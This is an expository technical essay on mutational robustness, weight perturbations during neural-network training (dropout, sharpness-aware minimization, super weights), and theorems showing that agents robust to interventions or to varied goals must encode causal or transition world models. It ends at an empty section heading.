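An organism is mutationally robust if its offspring tend to keep functioning when they carry mutations. Wilke and Adami (2003) explain in *Evolution of mutational robustness* why selection can favour this. Two strains might copy themselves equally fast, with a mutation in half of all offspring. If one mutation in ten is harmless in strain A, one in five is harmless in strain B, and the rest are lethal, then 55% of A's offspring and 60% of B's are viable, so B grows almost 10% faster. If nearly every offspring carries a mutation, B grows almost twice as fast.

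A strain's growth rate is its copying speed σ times the viable share of its offspring, Q. Wilke and Adami take Q = e^(−αμ), where μ is the mutation rate and α measures how harmful mutations are. A faster but more fragile strain A therefore loses to B when

μ > ln(σ_A/σ_B)/(α_A − α_B).

In their example, A copies itself 10% faster than B, but α is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, so B wins at mutation rates above 0.48. At a rate of 0.001, B's robustness would add only 0.02% to its growth. Selection for robustness is therefore weak unless mutations are common.

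Wilke, Adami and colleagues tested this in 2001 with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves imperfectly and compete for processor time. They started two populations from each of 40 ancestors, gave one population in each pair a mutation rate four times as high as the other's, and let both evolve for 1,000 generations. In 12 of the pairs, the organisms from the low-mutation population copied themselves at least 50% faster than their counterparts, and in two of these more than ten times faster. The team then had the two strains in each of the 12 pairs compete at various mutation rates. In every pair, the faster strain won at low rates, and the slower one drove it to extinction at high rates. This result became known as "survival of the flattest", because the winners at high mutation rates occupied lower but flatter fitness peaks.

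The switch happened at very high mutation rates. In *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) repeated the competitions and put the original switching points at 0.88 to 3.66 mutations per genome, with a mean of about 1.4. When they randomized the starting conditions, the mean rose to about 2.0. They list rates of 0.8 to 1.1 for three RNA viruses, which mutate unusually often, and less than 0.5 for four retroviruses. Smaller differences in copying speed would move the switch to lower rates, so robustness may still matter in nature. The effect does not occur in all simulations. In *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, populations on steep peaks beat those on flat ones in all but one competition, although the two had comparable overall replication rates.

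Robustness also remained partial where it did evolve. Edlund and Adami, in *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, found that up to about 30% of mutations became neutral in many cases, so most still had some effect. The genomes became robust as the effects of different mutations became more independent. *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* likewise reports that weaker interactions between genes make simulated organisms more robust, which lets them stay on higher, narrower fitness peaks. Wilke and Adami suspect that redundancy and the loss of highly optimized functions also contribute. None of these mechanisms measures an error and corrects it, so selection for mutational robustness need not produce anything like an integrator. Chance differences in protein numbers, which affect every generation, probably put more selection pressure on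 the integrator in *E. coli* than mutations did.

### What each training method perturbs

Ordinary training does not reward robustness to parameter changes, and may reduce it. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens (pieces of words), then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise worsened its predictions, even though the undisturbed models kept improving. Fine-tuning, which is later training on a narrower task, also did more damage the longer a model had trained. After the open model OLMo-1B was trained to follow instructions, the version that had seen 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the version that had seen 2.3 trillion. Models with 7 billion weights showed no such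 decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

Several training methods do perturb the network. At every training step, dropout switches off a new random set of units in a layer, each with probability p, and multiplies the outputs of the others by 1/(1 − p) to keep the expected total the same. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero, so training minimizes the average loss over such deletions. Suppose n units contribute equally to an output y and p is 0.5. Each contribution either doubles or disappears, so the output has a standard deviation of y/√n, which is 100% of y for a single unit but 10% for a hundred. Dropout therefore encourages a network to spread each computation over many units, which is again redundancy rather than feedback.

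Each training step estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples. The error in this estimate, called gradient noise, shifts the weights by the learning rate times the error. These shifts can influence which minimum training reaches, even though training does not explicitly average over them or search for the worst one. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) cites proofs that random errors in the training labels push the weights towards minima with a low sum of curvatures over all directions.

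A high learning rate limits the curvature in the steepest direction. On a parabola with curvature λ, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the weights get closer only if λ is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent therefore cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 200. This limit is still far above the zero curvature of an integrator. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that higher peak learning rates made small language models more robust to later changes, even at ten times the rate that gave the best model before those changes.

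Random weight perturbation trains a network to minimize its average loss under noise. For each batch, it adds a random number to every weight and computes the slope of the loss at the perturbed weights. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers with noise of 2% to 8%, relative to the largest weights in each group. With 7% noise at test time, a network trained without noise classified 47% of images correctly, and one trained with 8% noise classified 61% correctly. Gradually raising the noise during training brought this to 65%. Without test noise, the network trained without noise scored 79% and the one trained with 8% noise scored 77%, so the noise-trained network still lost 16 percentage points under test noise.

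Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, replaces the average with a worst case. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, define the objective as

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε),

where L is the loss, w the weights and ε a change to them of total length at most ρ. Finding the true maximum would be too expensive. SAM instead moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, computes the slope there, and uses it to update the original weights. A common value for ρ is 0.05. Spread evenly over a billion weights, that would change each one by less than two millionths.

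In the regulator, which has only one parameter, the worst case was three times the average. The ratio can be far larger in a network. For a small parameter change of length ρ near a minimum, the loss rises by about ½ρ² times the curvature in the direction of the change. If the loss is curved in only one of a million directions, a change in that direction raises it a million times as much as a change in a random direction does on average.

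Whether SAM minimizes a worst-case or an average-case measure of curvature depends on how many examples it uses per step. Wen and colleagues proved, for small ρ and small learning rates, that SAM minimizes the largest curvature when every step uses all the data. With one example per step, it minimizes the sum of curvatures, which is an average-case measure. Their argument may not apply to the batch sizes in between, which most training uses.

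In Jacobson and colleagues' experiments, SAM beat training with random noise when the test noise was 2% (79.1% accuracy against 77.7%) but did worse when it was 7% (53.6% against 61.4%). They attribute the worse result to large SAM perturbations, which push training into flat regions where the loss is still high and the slope too small for further progress. Watts and colleagues found that in language models with 60 million weights that had trained on many tokens, SAM reduced the damage from rounding weights to 4 bits by a factor of two to three. They also applied SAM to a model with about a billion weights, during a final 50 billion tokens after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary training. The drop in benchmark performance from rounding was then 40% smaller than in the same model without SAM. SAM also reduced how much the model forgot when later trained on mathematics and on instructions, but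 not on music data.

Rounding can also be part of training. Low-precision training rounds the weights to a coarse grid when it computes the loss, and usually keeps a finer copy for the updates. If the 16 values that four bits allow are evenly spaced between −m and m, where m is the size of the largest weight, rounding changes a weight by at most m/15, or about 6.7% of m. With eight bits the limit is 0.4%. Ordinary rounding turns each set of weights into one rounded network, so training only has to make that network work. If the weights are instead rounded up or down at random, training reduces the average loss over the nearby grid points.

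### Spare weights and super weights

Trained networks can lose many of their weights without much harm. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites an earlier finding that engineers can remove 30% to 50% of a pretrained language model's weights without retraining it. This is evidence of redundancy, but the removal is selective because the method deletes the smallest weights first.

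*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that deleting a single weight, called a super weight, can raise a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, about a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing. Deleting thousands of other unusually large weights does only slight harm, even if some are larger than the super weight, according to *The Super Weight*, a summary from Apple, where the researchers worked. Super weights are usually in an early layer, where they produce a very large signal that later layers pass along. This signal makes common function words less likely. Without it, the model gives these words too much probability and meaningful words too little.

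Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test in 2026. In five models, setting between one and six weights to zero severely damaged performance. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000 and reduced accuracy on four-choice science questions from 60.6% to 27.0%. In five other models, zeroing the two largest weights had almost no effect. But the team chose these weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues looked for the large signals that super weights produce, so these models may have super weights elsewhere.

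Some architectures may depend less on single weights. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) searched such models for the telltale signals of super weights and found true super weights in Qwen3-MoE but not in three others. Wesel suggests that training penalties to spread work across experts keep any one weight from becoming indispensable, and that Qwen3-MoE applies its penalty more loosely. No controlled training run has tested this explanation.

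A network can have both redundancy and super weights because they concern different directions of change. In a model with 7 billion weights and one super weight, a random deletion has a 1 in 7 billion chance of removing the super weight, so an average over random deletions would hardly reflect the effect of losing it. SAM with a radius of 0.05 would not cover this deletion. The largest weights in OLMo-1B are about 0.83, so setting one to zero moves the parameters more than 16 times as far. Dropout in the right layer should be more effective, since it would switch off the unit that feeds the super weight in a fraction p of training steps. A fatal deletion does not by itself violate structural stability, which concerns only small changes, but it does show that tolerance of most deletions is poor evidence of tolerance of all of them.

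### Which of the theorem's demands each process meets

| Process | Average or worst case | Exact success | Every direction of change | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection under mutation | Average over offspring | No | Only mutations that occur, weighted by frequency | Yes, offspring inherit the change |
| Dropout | Average | No | Only deletions of units | One training step |
| Gradient noise | Neither explicitly | No | Mostly directions in which batches disagree | Until later steps correct it |
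| Random weight perturbation | Average | No | All directions, weighted by probability | One batch |
| SAM | Worst case in name, average with one example per step | No | All directions within ρ in name, one uphill step in practice | One slope calculation |
| Low-precision training | Neither with ordinary rounding | No | One change for each set of weights | Yes, if the network also runs with rounded weights |

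None of these processes requires exact success, so the internal model principle does not imply that any of them will produce an internal model. Larger or more varied perturbations would not change this by themselves, because a system can meet an approximate target by becoming flatter or more redundant.

Persistence also helps only if a system can observe its errors and act again while the change lasts. An image classifier computes its answer in a single pass, so it cannot correct a disturbed weight by integrating its errors, however long the disturbance lasts. A controller that acts many times per episode could do so if training drew new noise for each episode and held it fixed until the episode ended. It would then be like the regulator with the jittering gain, for which an integrator is worth learning once the jitter is wide enough that the error the integrator removes outweighs its drawbacks.

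## Causal world models and success under every intervention

A system's environment can also change while the system's own parameters stay the same. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the room gets too cold, the thermostat switches on the air conditioner and makes the room even colder. A controller that kept working after every such rewiring would have to account for what each mechanism does. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved similarly that an agent with low regret after every intervention in a large family must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They present the result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem.

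### What the theorem requires and guarantees

A causal model consists of a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. Such a model predicts the results of interventions, unlike a record of correlations. In Levine's example, smoke is evidence of fire, but running a smoke machine does not make a fire more likely.

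The theorem concerns local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone. Examples include fixing a variable at a constant, swapping yes for no, and hiding some of the agent's inputs. A mixture picks one of several local interventions at random, with stated probabilities. The agent must keep its regret at or below δ under all mixtures of local interventions on all the variables. This is very demanding because mixtures can produce any probability distribution over the environment's variables.

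If the agent meets this condition, its policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. The error in each probability is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. An optimal agent's policies also determine the whole graph. When δ is positive, the recovered graph has no false arrows but may lack arrows for weak effects.

The result holds for "almost all" decision problems, excluding exact coincidences such as when one variable changes only the spread of another and the agent's expected utility depends only on the other's average. Near-coincidences are still included, and they matter when regret is positive. The proof divides by how much a variable changes the comparison between two decisions, so the error can be large for variables that hardly affect which decision is better.

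Richens and Everitt also proved the reverse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies after interventions, for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. Having low regret across the full family of interventions is therefore equivalent to having such a model.

### The assumptions about the agent and its task

The agent's decision must not change the environment variables that determine its utility. An image classifier meets this condition because its choice of label does not alter the picture. Most control and reinforcement learning problems do not meet it.

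The best policy must also depend on the domain, meaning the environment after a particular intervention. This rules out cases like the sloping golf green, where one fixed putter angle always works.

Finally, the policy receives a description of the intervention. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients. To choose well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The description makes the agent's task easier, so supplying it does not weaken the theorem. An agent that succeeds without the description could also succeed with it by ignoring it.

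The ban on experiments matters more. If the doctor found the best policy in each ward by trial and error, the full set of policies would still encode a causal model, but the doctor could have learned everything in it from those trials. The conclusion that an agent has already learned a causal model therefore applies only to agents that adapt without retraining.

Levine notes two further limits. The observer must know the agent's utility function, because otherwise the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and models. The theorem also does not establish whether the agent represents the model internally or, if it does, how.

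### How a change of decision reveals a probability

Suppose an agent guesses a binary variable X and scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Normally, X is 1 with probability p = 0.2. An experimenter forces X to 1 with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone, and tells the agent the value of q. The probability that X is 1 is then

q + (1 − q)p.

The best guess changes from 0 to 1 when this reaches one half, which happens at q = (0.5 − p)/(1 − p) = 0.375. An observer who does not know p can raise q until the agent changes its guess, then solve for p:

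p = (0.5 − q)/(1 − q) = 0.125/0.625 = 0.2.

An agent with some regret may change its guess too early or too late. For a given q, guessing 1 instead of 0 changes the expected score by 1.6q − 0.6. If δ is 0.04, either guess is acceptable for q between 0.35 and 0.4, so the observer's estimate of p can be anywhere from 0.167 to 0.231. Doubling δ to 0.08 widens this range to 0.130 to 0.259, roughly twice the width, which is the linear error in the theorem.

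The same method can show whether one variable causes another. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives an example in which an agent tries to match a binary variable A, and the experimenter tests whether another variable, B, affects A. With B fixed at 0, the agent changes its decision once the probability that the experimenter forces A to 1 reaches 2/7, which implies that A is 1 with probability 0.3 without that intervention. With B fixed at 1, that probability is 0.9, so B is a cause of A. In larger environments, the experimenter also fixes all other variables that could carry an indirect effect, so that only direct causes make a difference.

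Once the observer knows how a variable affects the utility, they look for the causes of that variable, then their causes, and so on. The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* uses the same induction to explain intuitively why the theorem should hold. An agent that controls its utility despite disturbances must account for the utility's direct causes, and then for whatever influences those.

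Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables, one of which could affect the other. Rather than training agents, they computed the best decision and let a simulated agent choose at random whenever the worse decision stayed within the regret bound. The method still found the correct causal structure in about 90% of the environments when the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any intervention. Guessing the direction of the arrow would succeed in half of them.

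The random choices probably made the agents easier to interpret, since the errors from switching too early in some trials and too late in others partly cancel out. An agent that always switched late would mislead the observer more. The theorem also assumes that the observer can ask for the agent's exact policy as often as necessary. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments the observer would need if each one yielded only a single sampled action.

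### What data sets and simulators supply

The proof may need a separate switch point for each variable under each setting of the others. With 20 binary variables, the other 19 have 524,288 possible settings, so the proof may need up to about 10 million switch points. It needs fewer if the observer already knows part of the graph.

Ordinary i.i.d. training supplies one domain, and correlations within one domain do not usually reveal the direction of causation. Suppose 40% of patients have a disease, and 80% of patients with a certain blood marker have it. A drug then gives everyone the marker. If the disease causes the marker, 40% of patients still have the disease, and "healthy" is the best guess for each patient. If the marker causes the disease, 80% will have the disease, and "ill" is the best guess. Both causal models fit the original records equally well, so a system cannot learn which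 guess to make from such records, however many it sees. As Richens and Everitt put it, transferring to new domains contains a hidden problem of causal discovery.

Training on several data sets supplies a few more domains. If the agent in the guessing example faces only q = 0.3 and q = 0.4, its correct guesses are 0 and 1. The first guess shows that p is at most 0.2/0.7 (about 0.29), and the second shows that p is at least 0.1/0.6 (about 0.17). An agent that believed p was 0.18 or 0.28 would make no mistakes on these data sets, but it would make mistakes on data collected at some other q near 0.375. Real data sets also tend to differ in several mechanisms at once, often without any record of which ones changed. For example, two hospitals may have different patients and different equipment.

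Simulators with randomized settings come closer to the theorem's condition. In robotics, engineers may randomize friction or mass in each episode, and Richens and Everitt count such changes to an environment's dynamics as interventions. But the range of the draws matters as well as their number. If a simulator drew q only from between 0.5 and 1, guessing 1 would always be right, whatever the value of p, and more draws from the same range would not help.

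Even a simulator that covers the full range usually rewards only the average result. Suppose q is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the agent changes its guess at 0.475 instead of 0.375. Its largest regret is 0.16, but its mean regret is 0.008. An observer would infer from the switch point that p is about 0.05 instead of 0.2. For small errors, the mean regret grows with the square of the error in the switch point, so halving the error in p requires cutting the mean regret to a quarter. A low mean regret therefore constrains the model less tightly than an equally low bound on the largest regret.

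### Two models that agree on all the training data

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can infer about an agent's decisions after an intervention. They assume that the agent acts as if it were maximizing expected utility according to an internal causal model. They also assume grounding, which means that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer knows all these effects.

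In the main example, an AI system chooses treatment 0 or 1 for each patient. Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe, and a variable Z describes their blood pressure. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that sets Z to 1. The table shows which treatment leads to a good outcome for each type during training, and which would do so with the drug according to two possible internal models, A and B.

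| Patient type | Z in training | What works in training | With Z set to 1, model A | With Z set to 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

In training, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. An agent that has learned either model A or model B prescribes treatment 1 and has no regret. Under model A, the intervention changes these rates to 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0. Under model B, it changes them to 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0, so an agent that has learned B switches to treatment 0. If A is correct, that agent's regret rises from 0 to 0.6.

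The models disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5. Those patients never have Z = 1 in training, so no training example shows what the drug would do to them. A larger sample of the same kind would not reduce the disagreement.

### When training behaviour rules out a decision

Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when an observer can be sure that the agent will avoid a given decision. For all patients whom training never showed with the new value of Z, the observer assumes the best possible results from that decision and the worst possible results from an alternative. If the alternative is still better overall, it is better in every model that fits the training data, and the agent will not choose the original decision.

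The condition is simple when outcomes are either good or bad, the agent sees no other information about the patient and its decision does not affect Z. Let π be the share of training cases in which Z already had the value that the intervention will impose. Let a be the alternative's advantage in success rate among those cases. The observer can rule the decision out exactly when

π(1 + a) > 1.

In the medical example, π is 0.4. Among patients with Z = 1, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time, so the advantage a is 0.5. The left side is 0.6, and the observer cannot exclude treatment 0. Excluding it with the same advantage would require π to be above two thirds. Since a is at most 1, the observer can rule out a decision in this way only if more than half of the training cases already had the new value of Z. If a is 0.1, more than 90% of the training cases must have had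 that value.

Training in several domains helps if some of them include part of the intervention. Suppose an intervention will set two independent variables, each of which has the required value in 70% of training cases. Both have it in only 49%, which is too few to rule anything out. If one variable was already set to its required value in another training domain, only the other variable's 70% counts there, and an advantage above about 0.43 is enough.

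Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that some mechanism has changed, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. Even data about the new patients may not be enough to rule one out. In a version of the example where the share of patients with Z = 1 rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the paper's bounds still leave both treatments possible, although tighter bounds may exist.

With assumptions about causal structure, an agent can predict more about the effects of interventions. If no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and the outcome, setting Z to 1 would give the success rates already seen among patients with Z = 1, which are 100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0. An agent whose model included this assumption would choose treatment 1.

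These limits allow for every internal model that fits the data, however contrived. A real training process may strongly favour some models, such as simpler ones, which would make the agent more predictable than the limits suggest. But an observer could learn this only by studying the training process or the system's internals, because the agent behaves the same way during training in either case.

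### When actions change the environment

Ceriscioli and Mohan remove the assumption that decisions do not affect the environment. In one of their examples, a system controls a lawn sprinkler. It receives the month as input, which affects the chance of rain, and it gains points if the grass is wet and loses points for using water. Turning on the sprinkler affects whether the grass is wet, so the original theorem does not apply.

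Their procedure again recovers the causal model from where the best decision changes, but the observer must already know the decision's immediate effects, their probabilities and their other causes. For the sprinkler, this means knowing how watering and rain together determine whether the grass is wet. The procedure can then recover how likely rain is in each month.

Sequential tasks require less prior knowledge. The procedure takes two consecutive time steps and treats the earlier action as another variable in the environment. It can then recover how that action affects the next step, provided the same rules apply at every step. The observer still needs to know any effects an action has within the same time step.

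Ceriscioli and Mohan also show that one agent can be enough to recover the model of an environment that several agents share, and that model can be used to compute the best policies for the others. The later conference paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), proves the main claim for agents whose actions affect their environment and extends it to sequential tasks. The procedure in the earlier workshop paper requires a policy that is exactly optimal under every mixture of interventions, and Ceriscioli and Mohan left policies with small regret to later work. This requirement is a serious restriction for trained systems, which are rarely optimal even in their training environment.

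### When the agent has to work out the domain

In practice, agents often aren't told what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent that already has a causal model can still plan then, by tracking the probability of each combination of state and domain. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* examines what any successful agent must store, whatever its method.

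The central case is a state that every near-optimal policy passes through, where the right action in one domain is wrong in the other. An agent can succeed in both domains only if its memory in that state differs between them, for the same reason as in Wentworth's repaired regulator theorem.

A numerical version allows for imperfect agents. Suppose the agent always reaches the state, delay barely lowers the result, and the wrong action lowers the expected result by 0.5. If the agent falls short of the best possible result by at most 0.05 in each domain, and both domains are equally likely, someone who could read its memory in that state could identify the domain at least 90% of the time. The guarantee disappears when the shortfall reaches 0.25, half the loss from the wrong action.

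This result is weaker than Richens and Everitt's, because the memory has to record only which of the two domains the agent is in. A second theorem shows that the probabilities of the next state can be recovered from memory. It assumes that the memory contains enough information to predict the values of a set of additional goals, chosen so that each value equals an average over possible next states. That assumption is already close to saying that the memory can predict the next state, so the theorem adds less than its conclusion suggests.

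The experiments use a small grid called ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork with a goal at the end of one arm. In one of the two domains, the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. After 5,000 training episodes, an agent without memory reached the goal in 19% of trials, although always committing to one arm would have succeeded in 50%. Three agents with memory reached it in 75% to 88%. An agent without memory that was given the name of the domain always succeeded.

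When the agents first arrived at the fork, a simple classifier could not identify the domain from their internal states, since nothing in the corridor reveals it. After they had entered an arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory and 50% of the time for the one without. The theorem is limited because it compares the agent with the best policy for each domain, and an agent that must try an arm to identify the domain cannot match both policies. In ForkWorld a wrong turn adds only a few steps, but where a first mistake is fatal, no agent could satisfy the theorem's premise.

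The need for memory also comes entirely from training on both domains. If the actions were never swapped during training, an agent without memory could reach the goal every time, and its success would give no reason to expect it to notice a swap later.

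## Agents that can pursue every goal of a given depth

An agent may have to pursue many different goals even in an environment whose rules never change. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that does well enough at every goal up to a certain depth must have a world model. Below, P is the true probability that action a leads from state s to state s′.

### Environment, goals and regret

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities stay the same over time, and the agent always sees the current state. Every state must also be reachable from every other state, which excludes irreversible events such as wrecking a machine beyond repair.

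Richens and colleagues write goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A simple goal specifies a set of acceptable states and actions and whether the agent must reach one now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, which the agent must complete in order. Sequences can be combined into an either-or goal, which the agent achieves by completing any one of them. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For example, a cleaning robot may have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charging station. This either-or goal has two sequences of three sub-goals each, so its depth is 3.

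The agent follows a deterministic policy, so the same goal and history always lead to the same action. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's regret, measured as a share of the best achievable probability of success, must be at most δ. If the agent always fails at even one achievable goal of depth n or less, it violates this condition for every δ below 1.

If the agent meets the condition, its policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

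|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

### How a choice between two counts reveals P

Suppose an observer wants to know P for one transition. The observer gives the agent a goal with m tries. In each try, the agent goes to state s and takes action a, and the try succeeds if the next state is s′. The agent can achieve the goal either by first taking action a and then getting at most k successes, or by first taking a different action b and then getting more than k. The first action only shows which option the agent has chosen, so the observer can stop watching after that step.

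Skill doesn't affect the number of successes, because the agent must take action a in every try. It can always return to s for the next try, since every state is reachable and there is no deadline. The number of successes therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. The best policy picks the more likely option. As k rises, "at most k" becomes more likely, and at some point the agent switches to it. An agent without regret switches when k reaches the median number of successes, which is close to mP, so dividing that k by m gives an estimate of P.

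With ten tries and P = 0.3, the probability of at most two successes is 38%, so an agent without regret chooses "more than two". The probability of at most three successes is 65%, so it chooses "at most three". The choice flips at k = 3, which gives the correct estimate of 3/10.

An agent with some regret may choose the less likely option if the two probabilities are close enough. In this example, the flip stays at 3 for any δ below 0.38. If δ is 0.5, the flip can come anywhere from 2 to 4, so the estimate can be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

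Each try contains two sub-goals: taking the action in the right state and getting the right result. The opening action adds one more, so a goal with m tries has depth 2m + 1. This is why the error bound contains n − 1 and a factor of 2.

### Common and rare transitions

With goals of depth 101, which allow 50 tries, and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for a transition with P = 0.5 and about 0.015 for one with P = 0.01. In the second case, the bound is larger than P itself. A transition with a probability of 1% never occurs in 50 tries about 60% of the time, so even a perfect agent would rather bet on it never occurring than on it occurring at least once. It would make the same choice if the transition were impossible. The agent therefore need not know that the transition can occur, even if it is a serious accident.

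With these values of n and δ, the bound exceeds P for every transition with a probability below about 2.2%. The bound shrinks slowly as depth increases. To bring it down to a tenth of P, the agent must handle goals of depth about 220 when P is 0.5, and about 22,000 when P is 0.01.

Great depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. If it maintains that rate up to depth 10,001, its policy still determines a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.022. This is because the number of successes in 5,000 tries is almost certain to be near 2,500, so choosing the wrong option nearly always fails unless k is also near 2,500. But the result of Lu and colleagues on long goals suggests that such performance is hard to sustain.

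The model also doesn't answer some causal questions. If a state consists of two variables that change in the same time step, the transition probabilities are usually not enough to determine which influences the other. Richens and colleagues infer that coping with new domains, as in the causal theorem, takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

### Why immediate goals need no world model

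A second theorem in the same paper concerns agents that pursue only immediate goals, which require the next state to belong to some set. To choose well, such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. The right choice is the same whether two actions lead to the target with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.06 and 0.04.

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer cannot bound the probability of any single transition from an agent's policy, even if that policy is optimal for all immediate goals. Their proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is optimal there whatever the transition probabilities are, so the agent's behavior is consistent with any probability from 0 to 1.

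The policy still contains some information about the environment, because if an agent prefers a to b for reaching s′, then a is at least as likely as b to lead there. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures the information in a policy that is optimal for a single reward. For an observer who at first considers all transition probabilities equally likely, this information equals the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. Specifying such an environment can take 1,900 separate probabilities, so 46 bits is far too little information for a world model.

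The goals in the main proof are more informative because the agent declares its choice separately from taking the action under test, so it has to compare success with failure for the same action rather than one action with another. Even with a single try, the agent's choice between "at most zero successes" and "more than zero" shows whether P is above one half. By contrast, an agent whose only goal is to eventually reach some state needs to know which transitions can happen but not how often they do, because without a deadline it can repeat any possible route until it gets there.

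### A smaller family of goals

The theorem assumes low regret on every goal of depth n or less, but its proof uses only a small part of these goals. For each transition, it uses one goal for each value of k. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so 50 tries for each require about 100,000 diagnostic goals. An observer could find the flip with only about six questions per transition by repeatedly halving the range of k.

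However, each of these goals is enormous when written out. In the paper's notation, each order of successes and failures is a separate sequence, and fifty tries can produce about 10¹⁵ of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that goals with only two sequences are enough. The agent chooses between r successes in a row, which have probability Pʳ, and t failures in a row, which have probability (1 − P)ᵗ. The observer varies r and t to find where the agent's choice flips.

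If P is 0.3, for example, ten failures in a row have a probability of 2.8%. A perfect agent therefore prefers two successes in a row (9%) to the ten failures, and the ten failures to three successes in a row (2.7%). These two choices show that P is between about 0.245 and 0.302. Cifuentes proved that the error of this method shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound. For imperfect agents, the proof requires δ below one half.

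These goals are simple to state but would be hard to learn from rewards. If P is 0.3, the probability of 50 failures in a row is about one in 56 million. Such a run would almost never occur in training that rewards success, and choosing the wrong option would barely lower the average reward. The theorem's condition still applies to these goals, because it compares the agent with the best policy as a ratio. In the original family, the better option always succeeds at least half the time, which makes good choices much easier to reward.

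### Random policies and hidden states

The original proof needs a deterministic agent. An agent that tosses a coin between the two options always gets at least half of the best possible success rate, because the options' success probabilities add up to 1. It therefore meets the condition with δ = 0.5 while revealing nothing about P. Cifuentes shows that for any δ below one half, a random policy must still choose the better option with higher probability whenever the options are far enough apart, so an observer who can read off the policy's probabilities can estimate P. The guarantee is weaker than for a deterministic agent: with 50 tries, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.12, compared with 0.075.

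The result also holds when the agent sees only part of the environment, and even when all states look the same to it. This extension is modest because the goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually visit s and take action a as often as necessary. It does not need to notice when it has succeeded. The agent needs knowledge of the environment only for the opening choice between the two options, and needs it there because the goals refer to true states that it cannot see. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if slowness were penalized. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in an environment where all states look the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

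Goyal and Yadav handle hidden states differently in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. They assume that the environment can return to its starting point, so an observer can recreate a history and query the agent about it repeatedly. An agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations. Imperfect resets add only a small error. Such a model seems closer to what we would expect an agent with limited senses to know.

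### The experiment with 20 states

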